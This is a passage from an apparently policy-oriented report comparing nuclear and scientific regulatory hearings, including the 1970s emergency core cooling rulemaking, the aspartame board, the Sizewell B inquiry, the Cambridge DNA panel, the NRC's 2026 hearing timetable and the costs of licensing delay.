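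Nobody had tried the system in a real accident, so designers relied on computer codes. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested it on a small model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Steam pressure drove most of the emergency water out through the broken pipe before it reached the heaters. The Atomic Energy Commission argued that the model was too small and too different from a power reactor to predict what a plant would do. In June 1971 it nonetheless issued interim criteria, one of which required companies to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 Celsius).

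The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two years earlier, thought that the criteria depended on codes nobody had properly tested. Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, led the group's criticism. Opponents were raising the same objection in one license case after another. In January 1972 the agency moved the question into a single rulemaking hearing for all plants and allowed participants to cross-examine witnesses, which is unusual in rulemaking.

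### What the cross-examination brought out

The hearings lasted about eighteen months. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) lists the participants as the agency's staff, three states, several utilities, all four major reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. The hearings produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony and 30,000 pages of supporting documents. At two minutes a page, reading it all would take one person about ten months of full-time work.

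Ford was neither a lawyer nor an engineer, but he did much of the questioning for the citizens' groups. The most damaging answers came from the government's own experts. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied fuel cladding at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named about thirty specialists who shared his reservations about the criteria. Engineers at Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran the Idaho experiments and developed one of the codes, described things the codes could not predict. An Aerojet manager acknowledged that agency officials had censored the company's safety reports, and said he thought they did so to avoid public questions.

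The record also included internal memos in which two of the agency's reviewers, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors before the interim criteria came out that nobody could predict the system's performance well enough to license plants on that basis. Outsiders learned from the memos that the staff had been divided over criteria it had appeared to support.

These were mostly facts about people and documents. The questioning established that the agency had presented the evidence as firmer than many of its own specialists believed it to be. It could not establish whether the water would reach the core of a large reactor, because no one had done the necessary experiment.

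At the end of 1973 the commissioners adopted permanent criteria. They lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (1,204 Celsius) and allowed no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness to oxidize, to keep the tubes from shattering. The rule also required cautious assumptions in the calculations. For example, companies had to treat the emergency water injected early in the accident as lost if the escaping steam would carry it away, as had happened in the Idaho model. The Union of Concerned Scientists still thought the criteria too weak.

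According to Benson, the agency then took the rare step of applying a major new requirement to reactors that already had licenses. Manufacturers redesigned their fuel with more, thinner rods, partly to keep each one cooler. Indian Point 1, a small plant north of New York City, shut down in October 1974 because its emergency cooling did not meet the requirements, and never ran again.

### Why it worked, and what it cost

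The citizens' groups, which could not have built a test rig or written a better code, succeeded because the government had already paid for the research and some of the researchers disagreed with the official conclusion. Cross-examination required these researchers to answer, in public and under oath, questions that their managers would have preferred not to discuss. A hearing on a new design like Long Mott's may have no such witnesses, because most people who know the fuel well work for the applicant's side.

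The documents mattered nearly as much, since a witness's own memo is the kind of clue that helped opponents in Block's experiment. Now that the staff's hearing file has been abolished, an opponent could have much more trouble finding a memo like Rosen and Colmar's.

The emergency cooling case also raises a difficulty for the theory behind the 2004 rules. The dispute was partly about what officials knew and why they had withheld it, and even the NRC accepts that cross-examination is useful for such questions. But a party has to argue for a formal hearing at the start, when nobody could have shown this. At that point the dispute seemed to be about calculations, for which questions from the judges should be enough under that theory.

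It also helped that the question applied to every plant. Sixty groups could share the cost of one case, and a single ruling covered the whole industry. The same effort in a hearing on one license would have changed one reactor at most.

The hearing took eighteen months, a long time to spend on one safety system, and engineers could not do research while they were testifying. The direct effect on licensing was smaller than it might seem, because the agency could keep granting licenses under the interim criteria during the hearing. As a result, companies built plants to a standard still in dispute and had to adapt them afterward. Benson reports that the hearings also damaged the Atomic Energy Commission's credibility and contributed to Congress's decision to abolish it. Whether these effects were harmful depends on one's opinion of the agency's dual role.

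### Could staff review or research have done the same?

Before the hearing, staff reviewers saw the weakness and objected, but the agency issued the interim criteria anyway. A more independent staff, or a procedure that published dissenting opinions as the FDA did in the eteplirsen case, might have exposed the disagreement in weeks, but managers would have had to publish the evidence against their own decision. The staff could have lowered the temperature limit without a hearing, and the drop from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees looks modest for a hearing record of 20,000 pages.

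Research could answer the physical question better than a hearing, but more slowly. In December 1978 the NRC ran the first simulation of a large pipe break in a small working reactor in Idaho. The emergency water reached the core, and the cladding stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations would have predicted. In 1988 the agency let companies use more realistic methods for those calculations. Some reactors may have run at lower power than necessary until then. The critics were right that the evidence in 1972 was poor, but the system probably worked better than they feared.

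The hearing complemented the research more than it competed with it. The dispute drew attention to how little safety research the agency had done, and in 1973 the commission set up a separate division for safety research. In the meantime, the cautious criteria gave some protection against a possibility that nobody could yet rule out.

The hearings concentrated on large pipe breaks and on whether the equipment would work, and the experiments also began with a different accident from the one that happened at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. There, a valve stuck open and slowly drained water from the reactor. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back, and about half the core melted. The sixty citizens' groups and four manufacturers at the hearings had strong reasons to find flaws in each other's arguments,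 but they were arguing about the question the agency had set.

### The case against cross-examining scientists

Many scientists regard cross-examination as a contest of verbal skill. A good engineer may think slowly and qualify every sentence, while a weaker one sounds certain. A lawyer can also make an honest statement of uncertainty sound like a confession. For example, an expert who is 99 percent sure that a weld will hold must answer yes when asked whether it could fail.

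The usual reply is that her own side can then ask how likely the failure is, and that judges who understand probability won't be impressed by the trick. This reply works well before a technical board but poorly before a television audience. Written testimony also helps, because the expert's full reasoning is already in the record.

A second complaint is that able people will refuse to testify if they expect hostile questioning. Some surely do, though government employees and company engineers have less choice than university professors. If those who refuse are mostly independent experts, cross-examination worsens the opponent's shortage of expertise. A board can reduce the harm by limiting questions to the disputed technical points and stopping personal attacks.

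The NRC prefers to have the judges ask the questions. Judges with technical training waste less time and have no reason to embarrass anyone. But they know only what is in the record, and a party that spots an evasive answer may be unable to follow it up, because the questions it submitted in advance were written for a direct answer.

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission held a rulemaking hearing on the environmental effects of nuclear waste without allowing cross-examination. Its main evidence was a statement of about 20 pages in which Frank Pittman, an agency official, described how the government would store the waste and predicted little harm. An appeals court overturned the part of the rule that relied on the statement, partly because nobody had been able to test Pittman's assurances. In 1978 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council*,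 holding that judges may not force agencies to use procedures that the law doesn't require. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent reactor fuel, and cross-examination might have shown in 1973 how much of the storage plan was uncertain.

Cost is a weaker objection to questioning experts at a hearing than people often suppose. If 15 lawyers, judges and engineers each spend 20 hours preparing and attending, at $300 an hour, one extra day of questioning costs $90,000. If that day also delayed a license whose owner loses $10 million a month, the total would rise by about $330,000. Holding the hearing during the staff review usually avoids the cost of delay, and the parties could then afford cross-examination on the two or three technical points most likely to decide the case.

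## Science courts, boards of inquiry, public inquiries and citizen panels

Governments have also set experts against each other outside license hearings, and who asked the questions and who made the decision varied. American scientists proposed a court run by scientists, the FDA let three professors rule on an artificial sweetener, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts asked a group of residents to judge genetic research. In Britain, a planning lawyer heard 340 days of argument about one reactor, and Parliament later replaced such inquiries with an examination that had a time limit.

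### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, thought government advisers too often acted as both advocate and judge of the same scientific claim. In 1967 he proposed an institution that would separate these roles. It would consider only the factual part of a dispute, leave the political and moral part to elected officials, and publish its findings.

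Nine years later a federal task force turned the idea into a procedure. *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) described a public hearing with a neutral referee, at which experts for each side would argue before a panel of scientists. The panelists would come from neighboring fields, so that they could follow the evidence without having already taken a position on it. Each side would list its factual claims, and the other would accept or challenge each one. The experts would then question each other about the disputed claims, and the panel would rule on those.

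If Edwin Lyman and Long Mott Energy had argued before a science court, the panel might have ruled on how often fuel particles fail at 1,800 degrees Celsius, but it would not have decided whether the people of Calhoun County should accept that failure rate.

The task force expected a government agency to sponsor each case, but no federal science court was ever held. Physics Today (1976) reported in May that the task force had not yet chosen an issue for a trial run, set a timetable or decided how much of the argument should be written. Minnesota came closer to holding a science court in 1977, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line and Governor Rudy Perpich offered one on its health effects. The farmers wanted it to consider more than health, and the two sides never agreed on terms.

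Their demand reflects one criticism of the science court, that whoever picks the factual question has already decided part of the political one. Critics also doubt that facts and values can be cleanly separated, because experts have to decide how much evidence is enough to call something a fact. Defenders reply that a panel could report what scientists know and how uncertain they are, and the politician who then made the decision could not pretend that the experts had made it. An FDA case a few years later tested both arguments.

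### The aspartame board

In July 1974 the FDA approved aspartame, a sweetener from the drug company G.D. Searle, for use in dry foods. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied how amino acids can damage the brain, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected. They gave up their right to a formal hearing in exchange for a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists. The FDA had never used one before.

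The hearing was delayed because FDA investigators had found problems in Searle's animal studies. GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987) describes how the FDA had 15 of the studies checked against the original records. An FDA team checked three, and university pathologists paid by Searle checked the other 12. The reviewers judged the data authentic. The delay helped the objectors. In 1978 one of them, Olney, went through the studies in the FDA's files and noticed 12 brain tumors among 320 rats that had eaten aspartame and none among 120 that had not. The FDA then added brain tumors to the board's agenda. Olney was able to notice the difference because he had access to the agency's files and the training to interpret them.

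The FDA's food safety bureau, Searle and the objectors each nominated five people for the board on aspartame, and the acting commissioner chose one from each list. Scientists, not lawyers, asked the questions at the three-day hearing in early 1980. In October the board found that aspartame was unlikely to cause brain damage but that the studies had not ruled out brain tumors. It withdrew the approval until Searle did more tests.

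The commissioner could overturn the board's decision. Arthur Hull Hayes, who had been commissioner for about three months, did so in July 1981, almost seven years after the objections.

The board mistakenly believed that two rats had died with tumors at 8 and 16 weeks, which would have been alarmingly early. They had died at about 69 and 76 weeks. The board also merged the two lower-dose groups and the two higher-dose groups, which made tumors appear to increase with dose. In order of rising dose, the four groups of 80 rats had 4, 1, 5 and 2 tumors, but the merged groups had 5 and 7. Searle and the FDA's food safety bureau could point out these problems only after the board had ruled. If the board had shown the parties a draft, they would probably have caught the error about the rats' ages within days.

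Hayes's advisers were also divided. Three of the five who reviewed the tumor question did not think Searle had ruled out a risk. One of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the rat data "worrisome" in an internal memo, according to UPI (1987). The statisticians calculated that Searle's studies had only about a 28 percent chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points in the tumor rate. Other advisers answered that Searle had made up for the small groups by feeding some rats 300 to 400 times the acceptable human dose.

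Everyone could accept the 28 percent figure and still disagree about whether aspartame should be sold. The law required a "reasonable certainty" that it was harmless, but no experiment can determine how much certainty is reasonable. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) explains that Searle had the burden of proof, so an additive that had not been shown to be either safe or unsafe might need further testing. The board's chairman later agreed that the board had been wrong about the rats and saw no reason to withdraw the approval. He still thought the board's decision was correct, because he would have liked firmer proof before aspartame went on sale.

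Commentators drew opposite lessons. Jasanoff (1993), in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, found that the board exposed disagreements well but gave the agency little help in deciding, because it kept science too separate from policy. She prefers less adversarial panels, such as the one that advised the FDA on sulfites, food preservatives that had caused fatal allergic reactions. The panel drafted a report recommending warning labels, then heard from consumers and the food industry at a public meeting. Afterward it advised the FDA to ban sulfites on some foods, including fresh produce at salad bars. The agency agreed, and the ban met no serious opposition.

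The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, reviewed the boards in 1985 and advised agencies to separate science from policy as far as possible. It blamed much of the cost and delay on poor management. Among other remedies, it recommended appointing the chairperson at the start and giving the board experienced staff.

ACUS better explains what went wrong with aspartame. The FDA never confined the board to the science, because it asked whether aspartame should stay approved as well as what the rat studies showed. The sulfite case was also easier, because people had already died and the panel did not have to decide how to treat an absence of proof. Lack of opposition to a decision also doesn't show that it was right.

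Dividing a review into stages may also keep an opponent's question from being examined, because a later panel believes an earlier stage settled it. Turner asked the board to examine how well Searle had run its experiments, and the board refused because it thought the earlier audit had settled the matter. A federal appeals court, in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, later wrote that the audit had not addressed the planning or execution of the studies, but the lead pathologist told GAO that his team had considered how Searle conducted them.

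The FDA convened only one other board of inquiry, in 1983, on the contraceptive Depo-Provera. ACUS thought the method should be tried further and suggested it to other agencies.

### The Sizewell B inquiry

A British minister could order a public inquiry before deciding on a controversial building project. The developer and its opponents called witnesses and cross-examined each other's. An inspector then wrote a report with a recommendation for the minister, who made the decision.

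The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that produced most of England's electricity, wanted to build Britain's first pressurized water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning barrister, opened a public inquiry into the proposal in January 1983, with technical experts advising him. According to The National Archives, the inquiry sat for 340 days and closed in March 1985, and Layfield delivered most of his report 21 months later. The government approved the plant in March 1987.

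Much of this time was due to the range of subjects the inquiry covered. Besides safety and the need for the plant, it considered waste, farming, fisheries, jobs, water supply, transport, coastal erosion, housing and the landscape.

The Department of Energy had spent about £890,000 on the inquiry by March 1986, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. That figure excludes other running costs and everything the parties spent. The generating board could afford lawyers and engineers for two years of hearings, but many objectors could not. At a preliminary meeting in June 1982, one objector asked for public money. Layfield passed the objectors' arguments to the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson (Hansard, 1982), who refused to provide it. The Independent's *Government should pay inquiry objectors* (1988) reviewed an academic study of the inquiry that recommended improvements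 to the system.

In *Meeting of closed minds*, the economist John Kay notes that the Sizewell B inquiry heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection, but argues that it still reached the wrong conclusion. In his view, the plant would not have made economic sense even if wholesale electricity prices had been twice as high. The inquiry's admirers judged it by its thoroughness. The Spectator's editorial *Decide for Sizewell* (1987) praised the clarity of Layfield's 3,000 pages and doubted that he had left out any reasonable objection.

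An inspector can deal fairly with every argument and still misjudge one, so both views may be right. Objectors challenged the economics at Sizewell, but the generating board was a monopoly and knew its costs far better than they did. The prospect of investors risking their own money later brought out facts that 340 days of questions had not. In 1989, when the government was preparing to sell the electricity industry to private investors, estimates of nuclear costs rose so much that it withdrew the nuclear plants from the sale.

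The inquiry did not finish the safety review either. Layfield recommended that the nuclear inspectorate, the safety regulator, do further work, as a question recorded in Hansard (1987) shows.

### The six-month examination

The inquiry in the 1990s into a fifth terminal at London's Heathrow airport was even longer. The Planning Act 2008 then created a new procedure for nationally important projects. A panel of planning inspectors has six months to examine an application and three more to write its recommendation, and the minister then has three months to decide.

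The inspectors ask most of the questions themselves, largely in writing. As in an informal NRC hearing, a party may question another party's witness only if the inspectors think it necessary. Government policy statements settle the country's need for nuclear power beforehand, and the inspectors leave reactor safety to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, whose staff review includes no contested hearing. British objectors can therefore raise concerns about traffic and wildlife, but they have no hearing in which to challenge a reactor's fuel, as American objectors can by filing a contention.

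In 2021, inspectors examined Sizewell C, a plant with two reactors next to Sizewell B, within the six-month limit. But the developer had spent eight years between its first consultation and its application, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the government's 2025 review of nuclear regulation. The review attributes delays to long preparation, excessive documents and slow decisions. The time limit itself may explain some of the preparation, because a developer with only six months to answer questions has good reason to answer every conceivable one in advance.

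*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, led by the economist John Fingleton (2025), looked for ways to build plants faster without making them less safe. Its planning recommendations included simpler preparation and examinations in proportion to the project. Burges Salmon reports that Fingleton also wanted inspectors to issue an interim recommendation before the first deadline of the examination. Both sides would then learn early which issues mattered, but the inspectors would have to form a view before objectors had submitted most of their evidence, and might be reluctant to change it.

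The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In its March 2026 announcement, *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, it promised to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 without compromising safety. It was also considering whether its changes to judicial review, the main way to challenge a project in court, should cover other kinds of infrastructure. A coalition of 25 civil society groups found the taskforce's earlier proposals lacking in "credibility and rigour", according to *Paul Dorfman on Bonfire of Red Tape*, a page by the campaign group Salisbury CND. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a research group, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

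### The Cambridge citizen panel

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists insert genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had just issued safety guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge wanted to ban the work, and the city council held two packed public meetings.

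Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and set up an Experimentation Review Board to study them. Reports of its size range from seven to nine members. According to Cambridge Day, the board's members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a physician and a scholar of urban development, and none had experience in biological research.

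The members met twice a week for about four months and, like a jury, heard scientists from both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they took 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council made almost all of their recommendations law in February. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's last attempt at a complete ban failed at the same meeting.

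The extra rules dealt with the people who would be exposed first. Laboratories had to include technicians on their biohazard committees and train their workers in safety, according to the National Library of Medicine. The city's law also applied to private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not bind. A permanent citizens' committee took over supervision. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the original board advising the new committee in December 1977 to begin with a broad review.

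The obvious criticism is that people without scientific training cannot tell a strong technical argument from a polished one. Cambridge Day notes that the scientists in favor of the research had the more polished case, although the data were on their side too. The members had about two hours for each witness, more time than most lay judges have. They could also hear each side's experts answer the other's, which helped human judges in the AI debate experiments. Part of their question was how much risk a crowded city should accept for the sake of research, which science cannot answer.

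Many scientists also worried that each town would write its own rules and drive research away. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from the late 1970s as the feared hazards failed to appear, and Cambridge became a center of the biotechnology industry. These outcomes suggest that the panel was right to let the work continue and that its rules did little harm, but they don't show that it could recognize a dangerous technology, because this one turned out much safer than its opponents had feared.

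### Comparing the designs

| Procedure | Who controls the questions | Opponents' resources | Force of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science court (proposed) | Sponsoring agency picks the issue; opposing experts question each other | Would depend on the sponsor | Findings of fact only |
| Aspartame board | FDA and the parties agree on the issues; scientists ask | Olney's own research and access to FDA files | Stands unless the commissioner overturns it |
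| Sizewell B inquiry | Minister sets very broad terms; the parties cross-examine | No public money | Recommendation to the minister |
| British examination | Inspectors ask; policy and safety mostly excluded | Mostly their own | Recommendation to the minister |
| Cambridge panel | Council sets one question; residents ask | Local scientists who opposed the research | Recommendation to the council |

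A narrow agenda saved time but often left out what opponents cared about most, such as the need for a power line in Minnesota, the quality of Searle's experiments, or the safety of a British reactor. At Sizewell B almost everything was open to argument, and the hearings took more than two years. Cambridge avoided both problems fairly well by giving its panel a single question and letting it decide how to investigate. That probably worked because the question was about one kind of laboratory in one city.

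Opponents did best where they already had expertise. Olney was a brain researcher, and the critics in Cambridge included the Nobel Prize-winning Harvard biologist George Wald. The neighbors of a pebble-bed reactor are unlikely to include a specialist in coated fuel, so a citizen panel on such a plant would need money for independent experts, which some Canadian hearings have provided.

A body's legal power was a poor predictor of its influence. The aspartame board had the most formal power, but the commissioner reversed its decision. The Cambridge panel could only advise, yet the council adopted nearly everything it proposed, probably because a unanimous panel of residents helped a divided council settle its dispute. British ministers can also overrule inspectors after months of work. In 2022 the inspectors advised against approving Sizewell C until the developer had resolved how the plant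 would get a permanent water supply, but the minister approved it anyway.

Because the aspartame board had formal power, Hayes could not simply ignore it, as he might have ignored a recommendation. He published a long decision that answered the board's findings one by one, so Olney, Turner and the dissenting statisticians could see exactly why he thought they were wrong.

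## When a hearing delays a license and what the delay costs

A hearing delays a license only if it ends after everything else the license depends on. For a new reactor, the other long task is usually the staff review, so when a hearing starts can matter more than how long it lasts.

### The license waits for the slower process

Suppose the NRC staff need 18 months to review an application, and a licensing board needs 10 months to hear and decide an admitted contention. If the hearing starts when the staff finish, the applicant waits 28 months for its license. If the hearing starts at month 5, it ends at month 15, three months before the staff finish, and does not delay the license.

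Late objections are harder to fit in. If the board admits one at month 16 and needs 6 months to decide it, the license comes at month 22. That is a delay of 4 months, although the hearing is much shorter than the first one. If the review lasts R months, and the hearing starts at month s and lasts h months, then

delay = s + h − R, or zero if the result is negative.

A 10-month hearing therefore does not delay an 18-month review if it begins by month 8. By the same formula, hearings are more likely to cause delay when reviews are shorter. If the hearing begins at month 12, it adds nothing to a 30-month review but 4 months to an 18-month one.

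The model assumes that the hearing doesn't slow the review. If preparing testimony takes a fuel specialist away from the application for three weeks, and nobody else can do her work, even a hearing that ends early could delay the license by three weeks.

A company that applies to extend a reactor's license at least five years before it expires may keep running the reactor until the NRC decides, even if the license expires first. The owner of Indian Point, north of New York City, applied in 2007 to extend two licenses that expired in 2013 and 2015. New York State and environmental groups contested the extension for almost a decade while both reactors kept operating.

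### Why hearings used to come second

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's older timetable, as published on FindLaw, a board had 140 days from the hearing notice to rule on objections. The board then built its schedule around the dates when the staff expected to issue their reports. The NRC explained in March 2026 that evidentiary hearings generally did not begin until the staff had finished. This made some sense because the staff are a party and can testify more usefully once they have reached a conclusion.

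Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, quotes the agency as saying that its model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary stage, which had on average taken substantially longer. An 18-month review followed by a nine-month hearing takes 27 months, but the ADVANCE Act of 2024 gives the NRC 25 months to decide on certain combined licenses. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 allows only 18 months for any new reactor and one year for the continued operation of an existing one. To meet these deadlines in a contested case, the NRC had to hold the hearing during the review.

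### The timetable in the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule, which takes effect on December 3, requires a board to begin the evidentiary hearing soon after it admits a contention, unless the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to ask for a ruling without a hearing. The rule also sorts cases into three tracks.

| | Standard | Focused | Expedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | New reactor that doesn't rely on an approved design | License extension, most license changes, repeat of a reactor already built and operated | Small increase in a reactor's power |
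| Time to request a hearing | 60 days | 45 days | 30 days |
| Standard Hearing Completion Date, counted from the hearing notice | Day 262 | Day 217 | Days 147 to 162 |
| Expected length of the whole proceeding | About 11 to 13.5 months | About 11 to 13.5 months | Under 6 months |

The day counts come from Gayed, and the expected lengths from National Law Review, which cites the rule's pages in the Federal Register. The NRC usually schedules 18 or 12 months to review and decide an application, and the hearing has to fit within that time. Press accounts give different figures for hearings. The Vanguard USA, for example, gives 18 and 12 months as the deadlines for Standard and Focused hearings, and six months for Expedited ones.

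In a Standard case, the 262 days consist of 60 days to request a hearing, 32 for the other parties' answers and the objector's reply, 35 for the board to rule on admission, and 135 for it to hear and decide the contentions. In a Focused case, the last two periods are 30 and 110 days. The board can extend its deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances.

Admission in a Standard case now takes 127 days, only 13 fewer than under the old timetable, so most of the time saved comes from starting the evidentiary stage earlier and shortening it from at least nine months to about four and a half.

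The proceeding may continue after the completion date, but some hearing schedules then become shorter, and new issues must meet the stricter standard for late objections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission designed its March proposal to allow two consecutive hearings within 18 months, the second on problems that arose during the review.

In the Long Mott case, the NRC announced the opportunity for a hearing on June 10, 2025. A 262-day limit would have expired on February 27, 2026, eight months before the staff completed their safety evaluation. Long Mott Energy filed its main financial supplements in early March, a few days after that limit, so Waterkeeper might have had to meet the stricter standard to dispute anything new in them. The board would also have needed to work faster. It ruled on Waterkeeper's petition 226 days after the notice, and the government shutdown accounts for only 43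 of those days.

### Arguing before the staff have finished

The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that the contested hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", according to The Vanguard USA. He expects it to end no later than the staff review. That forecast is reasonable for objections raised at the start, because if the NRC issues the hearing notice two months into an 18-month review, day 262 after the notice falls between months 10 and 11 of the review.

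The NRC is less certain to keep its schedule when objections come late. A board that takes 135 days can admit an objection as late as about month 13.5 without delaying the license. An objection to the staff's final safety evaluation will almost always come after that, because the staff publish the evaluation near the end of the review. At Long Mott, Dow announced the permit ten days after the staff finished their evaluation. So the NRC can keep its schedule only if boards admit few of these objections or decide them very quickly.

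When a hearing runs in parallel with the staff's review, the parties argue before the staff have reached their conclusions. An opponent cannot base her case on the safety evaluation, and the applicant may replace a disputed calculation after the board has ruled on it. If a third of early hearings were wasted this way, the extra expense could still be small compared with the cost of the delay they avoid, but a group that relies on donations may not be able to pay an expert twice.

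Finding a fault early also helps the applicant. If a board finds one at month 10, the applicant has eight months to correct it during the review, but at month 28 the applicant would have to reopen a finished application.

Industry lawyers had pressed for faster hearings. The law firm Orrick argued that earlier reforms, including those of 2004, had left the process formalistic, lengthy and costly. Gayed, who recommended a nuclear utility's shares in the same article, called the savings on paperwork modest and said that the value to investors lay in the time saved.

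The NRC's own figures support him. It expects about 15 cases a year to draw a hearing request, about nine to have the request granted and about five to reach an evidentiary hearing. Applicants, objectors and the agency would together spend $46.5 million a year on contested cases instead of $59.9 million, a saving of about $900,000 per case. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026) reports the agency's March forecast of $51.7 million in savings over five years. The final rule raised the forecast to $67.4 million, with about half going to applicants.

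In response to critics, the NRC dropped its proposals on lawyers and early evidence and added 10 to 20 days to several of the boards' deadlines. Gayed thinks these concessions will make the rule easier to defend in court, because it will be harder to argue that the agency has shut objectors out. An objector to a license extension now has 45 days instead of about 60 to prepare a petition, though NRC Chairman Ho Nieh says the rule preserves public participation.

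### What a month of delay costs

The cost of a delay to the owner depends mostly on how much the owner has already spent. Suppose a finished 1,000-megawatt reactor that cost $6 billion sits idle because it has no license. Running 90 percent of the time, it would produce about 657,000 megawatt-hours a month. If the owner has to buy that electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour instead of generating it for $10 in fuel and other running costs, each idle month costs about $20 million.

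At 6 percent, interest on the $6 billion comes to another $30 million a month, but the owner would owe it even if the reactor were running. The loss from the delay is the electricity the plant would have sold, so it is closer to $20 million a month than to $50 million. The interest still matters greatly to a company with little cash, because it has to keep paying without any income from the plant.

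If the same company were instead waiting for a construction permit, having spent $150 million on design and licensing, it would pay $750,000 a month in interest and perhaps $2 million a month to keep its project team together. The total is less than $3 million a month, about a seventh of the cost in the earlier case. The delay could cost considerably more if the company has already ordered equipment or promised a builder a starting date.

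In 1979 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that delaying a nuclear plant cost $3.6 million a month, or roughly $16 million in 2026 prices. In early 2023 Georgia Power, which owned 45.7 percent of the two reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, told investors that each further month of delay would add up to $15 million to its construction costs for the first reactor and up to $35 million for the second, before interest. That implies up to about $33 million and $77 million a month for all the owners together. These were construction delays with a large workforce on site, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a hearing held before construction begins.

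A delay also harms the public if fossil fuel plants generate the electricity in the meantime. A gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so replacing one month of the reactor's output with gas would emit about 260,000 tons. Coal would emit around 660,000. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated the damage at about $190 a ton, a figure the Trump administration has since abandoned. By that estimate, a month of gas would do $50 million of harm and a month of coal $125 million, both more than the owner's loss.

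Delay can also cause deaths from air pollution. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007, from European data, that coal power causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and gas about 3. At those rates, a month's delay would cause about 16 deaths if coal replaced the reactor's output and 2 if gas did. American coal plants with modern filters probably cause fewer deaths than this. The harm would also be much smaller where the reactor would have displaced wind power, or where the region had more electricity than it needed.

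Objectors bear none of these costs, and a licensing board does not weigh them when it rules on a safety contention. This is a serious argument for limiting the length of hearings, but it applies equally to the months an applicant loses by filing an incomplete application.

Uncertainty about how long licensing will take can cost an applicant more than the delay. Suppose lenders don't know whether a license will take 18 months or 40, and charge one percentage point more as a result. On an average debt of $3 billion over six years of construction, the extra interest is $180 million, as much as leaving the finished reactor idle for nine months would cost. A published completion date for the review may therefore be worth something to an applicant even in an uncontested case, provided that lenders believe it.

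### Shoreham

Two finished reactors that stood idle in the 1980s, Shoreham in New York and Seabrook in New Hampshire, are among the best-known examples of costly licensing delay. They illustrate how many different causes a delay can have, but measuring how hearings affected the average plant requires statistics on many plants.

The Long Island Lighting Company announced Shoreham in 1966, at an expected cost of about $75 million. It later enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts, which meant more work before it could get a permit. Opponents contested the construction permit in hearings that ran from 1970 to 1973. This is the clearest case at either plant of hearings causing delay, though the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling, issued during those hearings, would have required a fuller environmental review anyway.

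Construction then took about eleven years, partly because of design changes after the Three Mile Island accident and partly because of poor management. New York's utility regulators later blamed mismanagement for about $1.4 billion of the cost and refused to let the company charge its customers for it. In August 1983 a crankshaft broke during a test of one of the emergency diesel generators, which have to power the cooling pumps if the grid fails. The company had to repair and retest the generators before it could expect a full license.

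By then the plant had a different problem, which was emergency planning. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had required a workable emergency plan for the area within about 10 miles of a reactor before the reactor could run at full power. In February 1983 Suffolk County's legislature resolved that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the county and the state refused to take part in planning. The company proposed to direct the evacuation with its own employees, but in 1985 a licensing board ruled that the company had no legal authority to do so.

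The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that a board could assume that local officials would help in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. Shoreham received its full-power license in April 1989. Two months earlier, the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar, and the state later dismantled it. The plant had cost more than $5 billion and never sold electricity commercially.

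Opponents used the hearings to enforce the emergency planning requirement, and the NRC might have accepted the company's plan sooner if there had been no hearings. But abolishing the hearings would not have persuaded the county to cooperate, and the NRC would still have had to decide whether a plan to evacuate without the police was credible.

### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire received its permit for two reactors at Seabrook, on the coast, in 1976. The dispute that followed was about the plant's cooling system, which would draw in seawater through tunnels and return it warmer. The Environmental Protection Agency first rejected the system, then accepted it. The NRC suspended construction for about six months in 1977 and for three weeks in 1978 while the dispute was unresolved.

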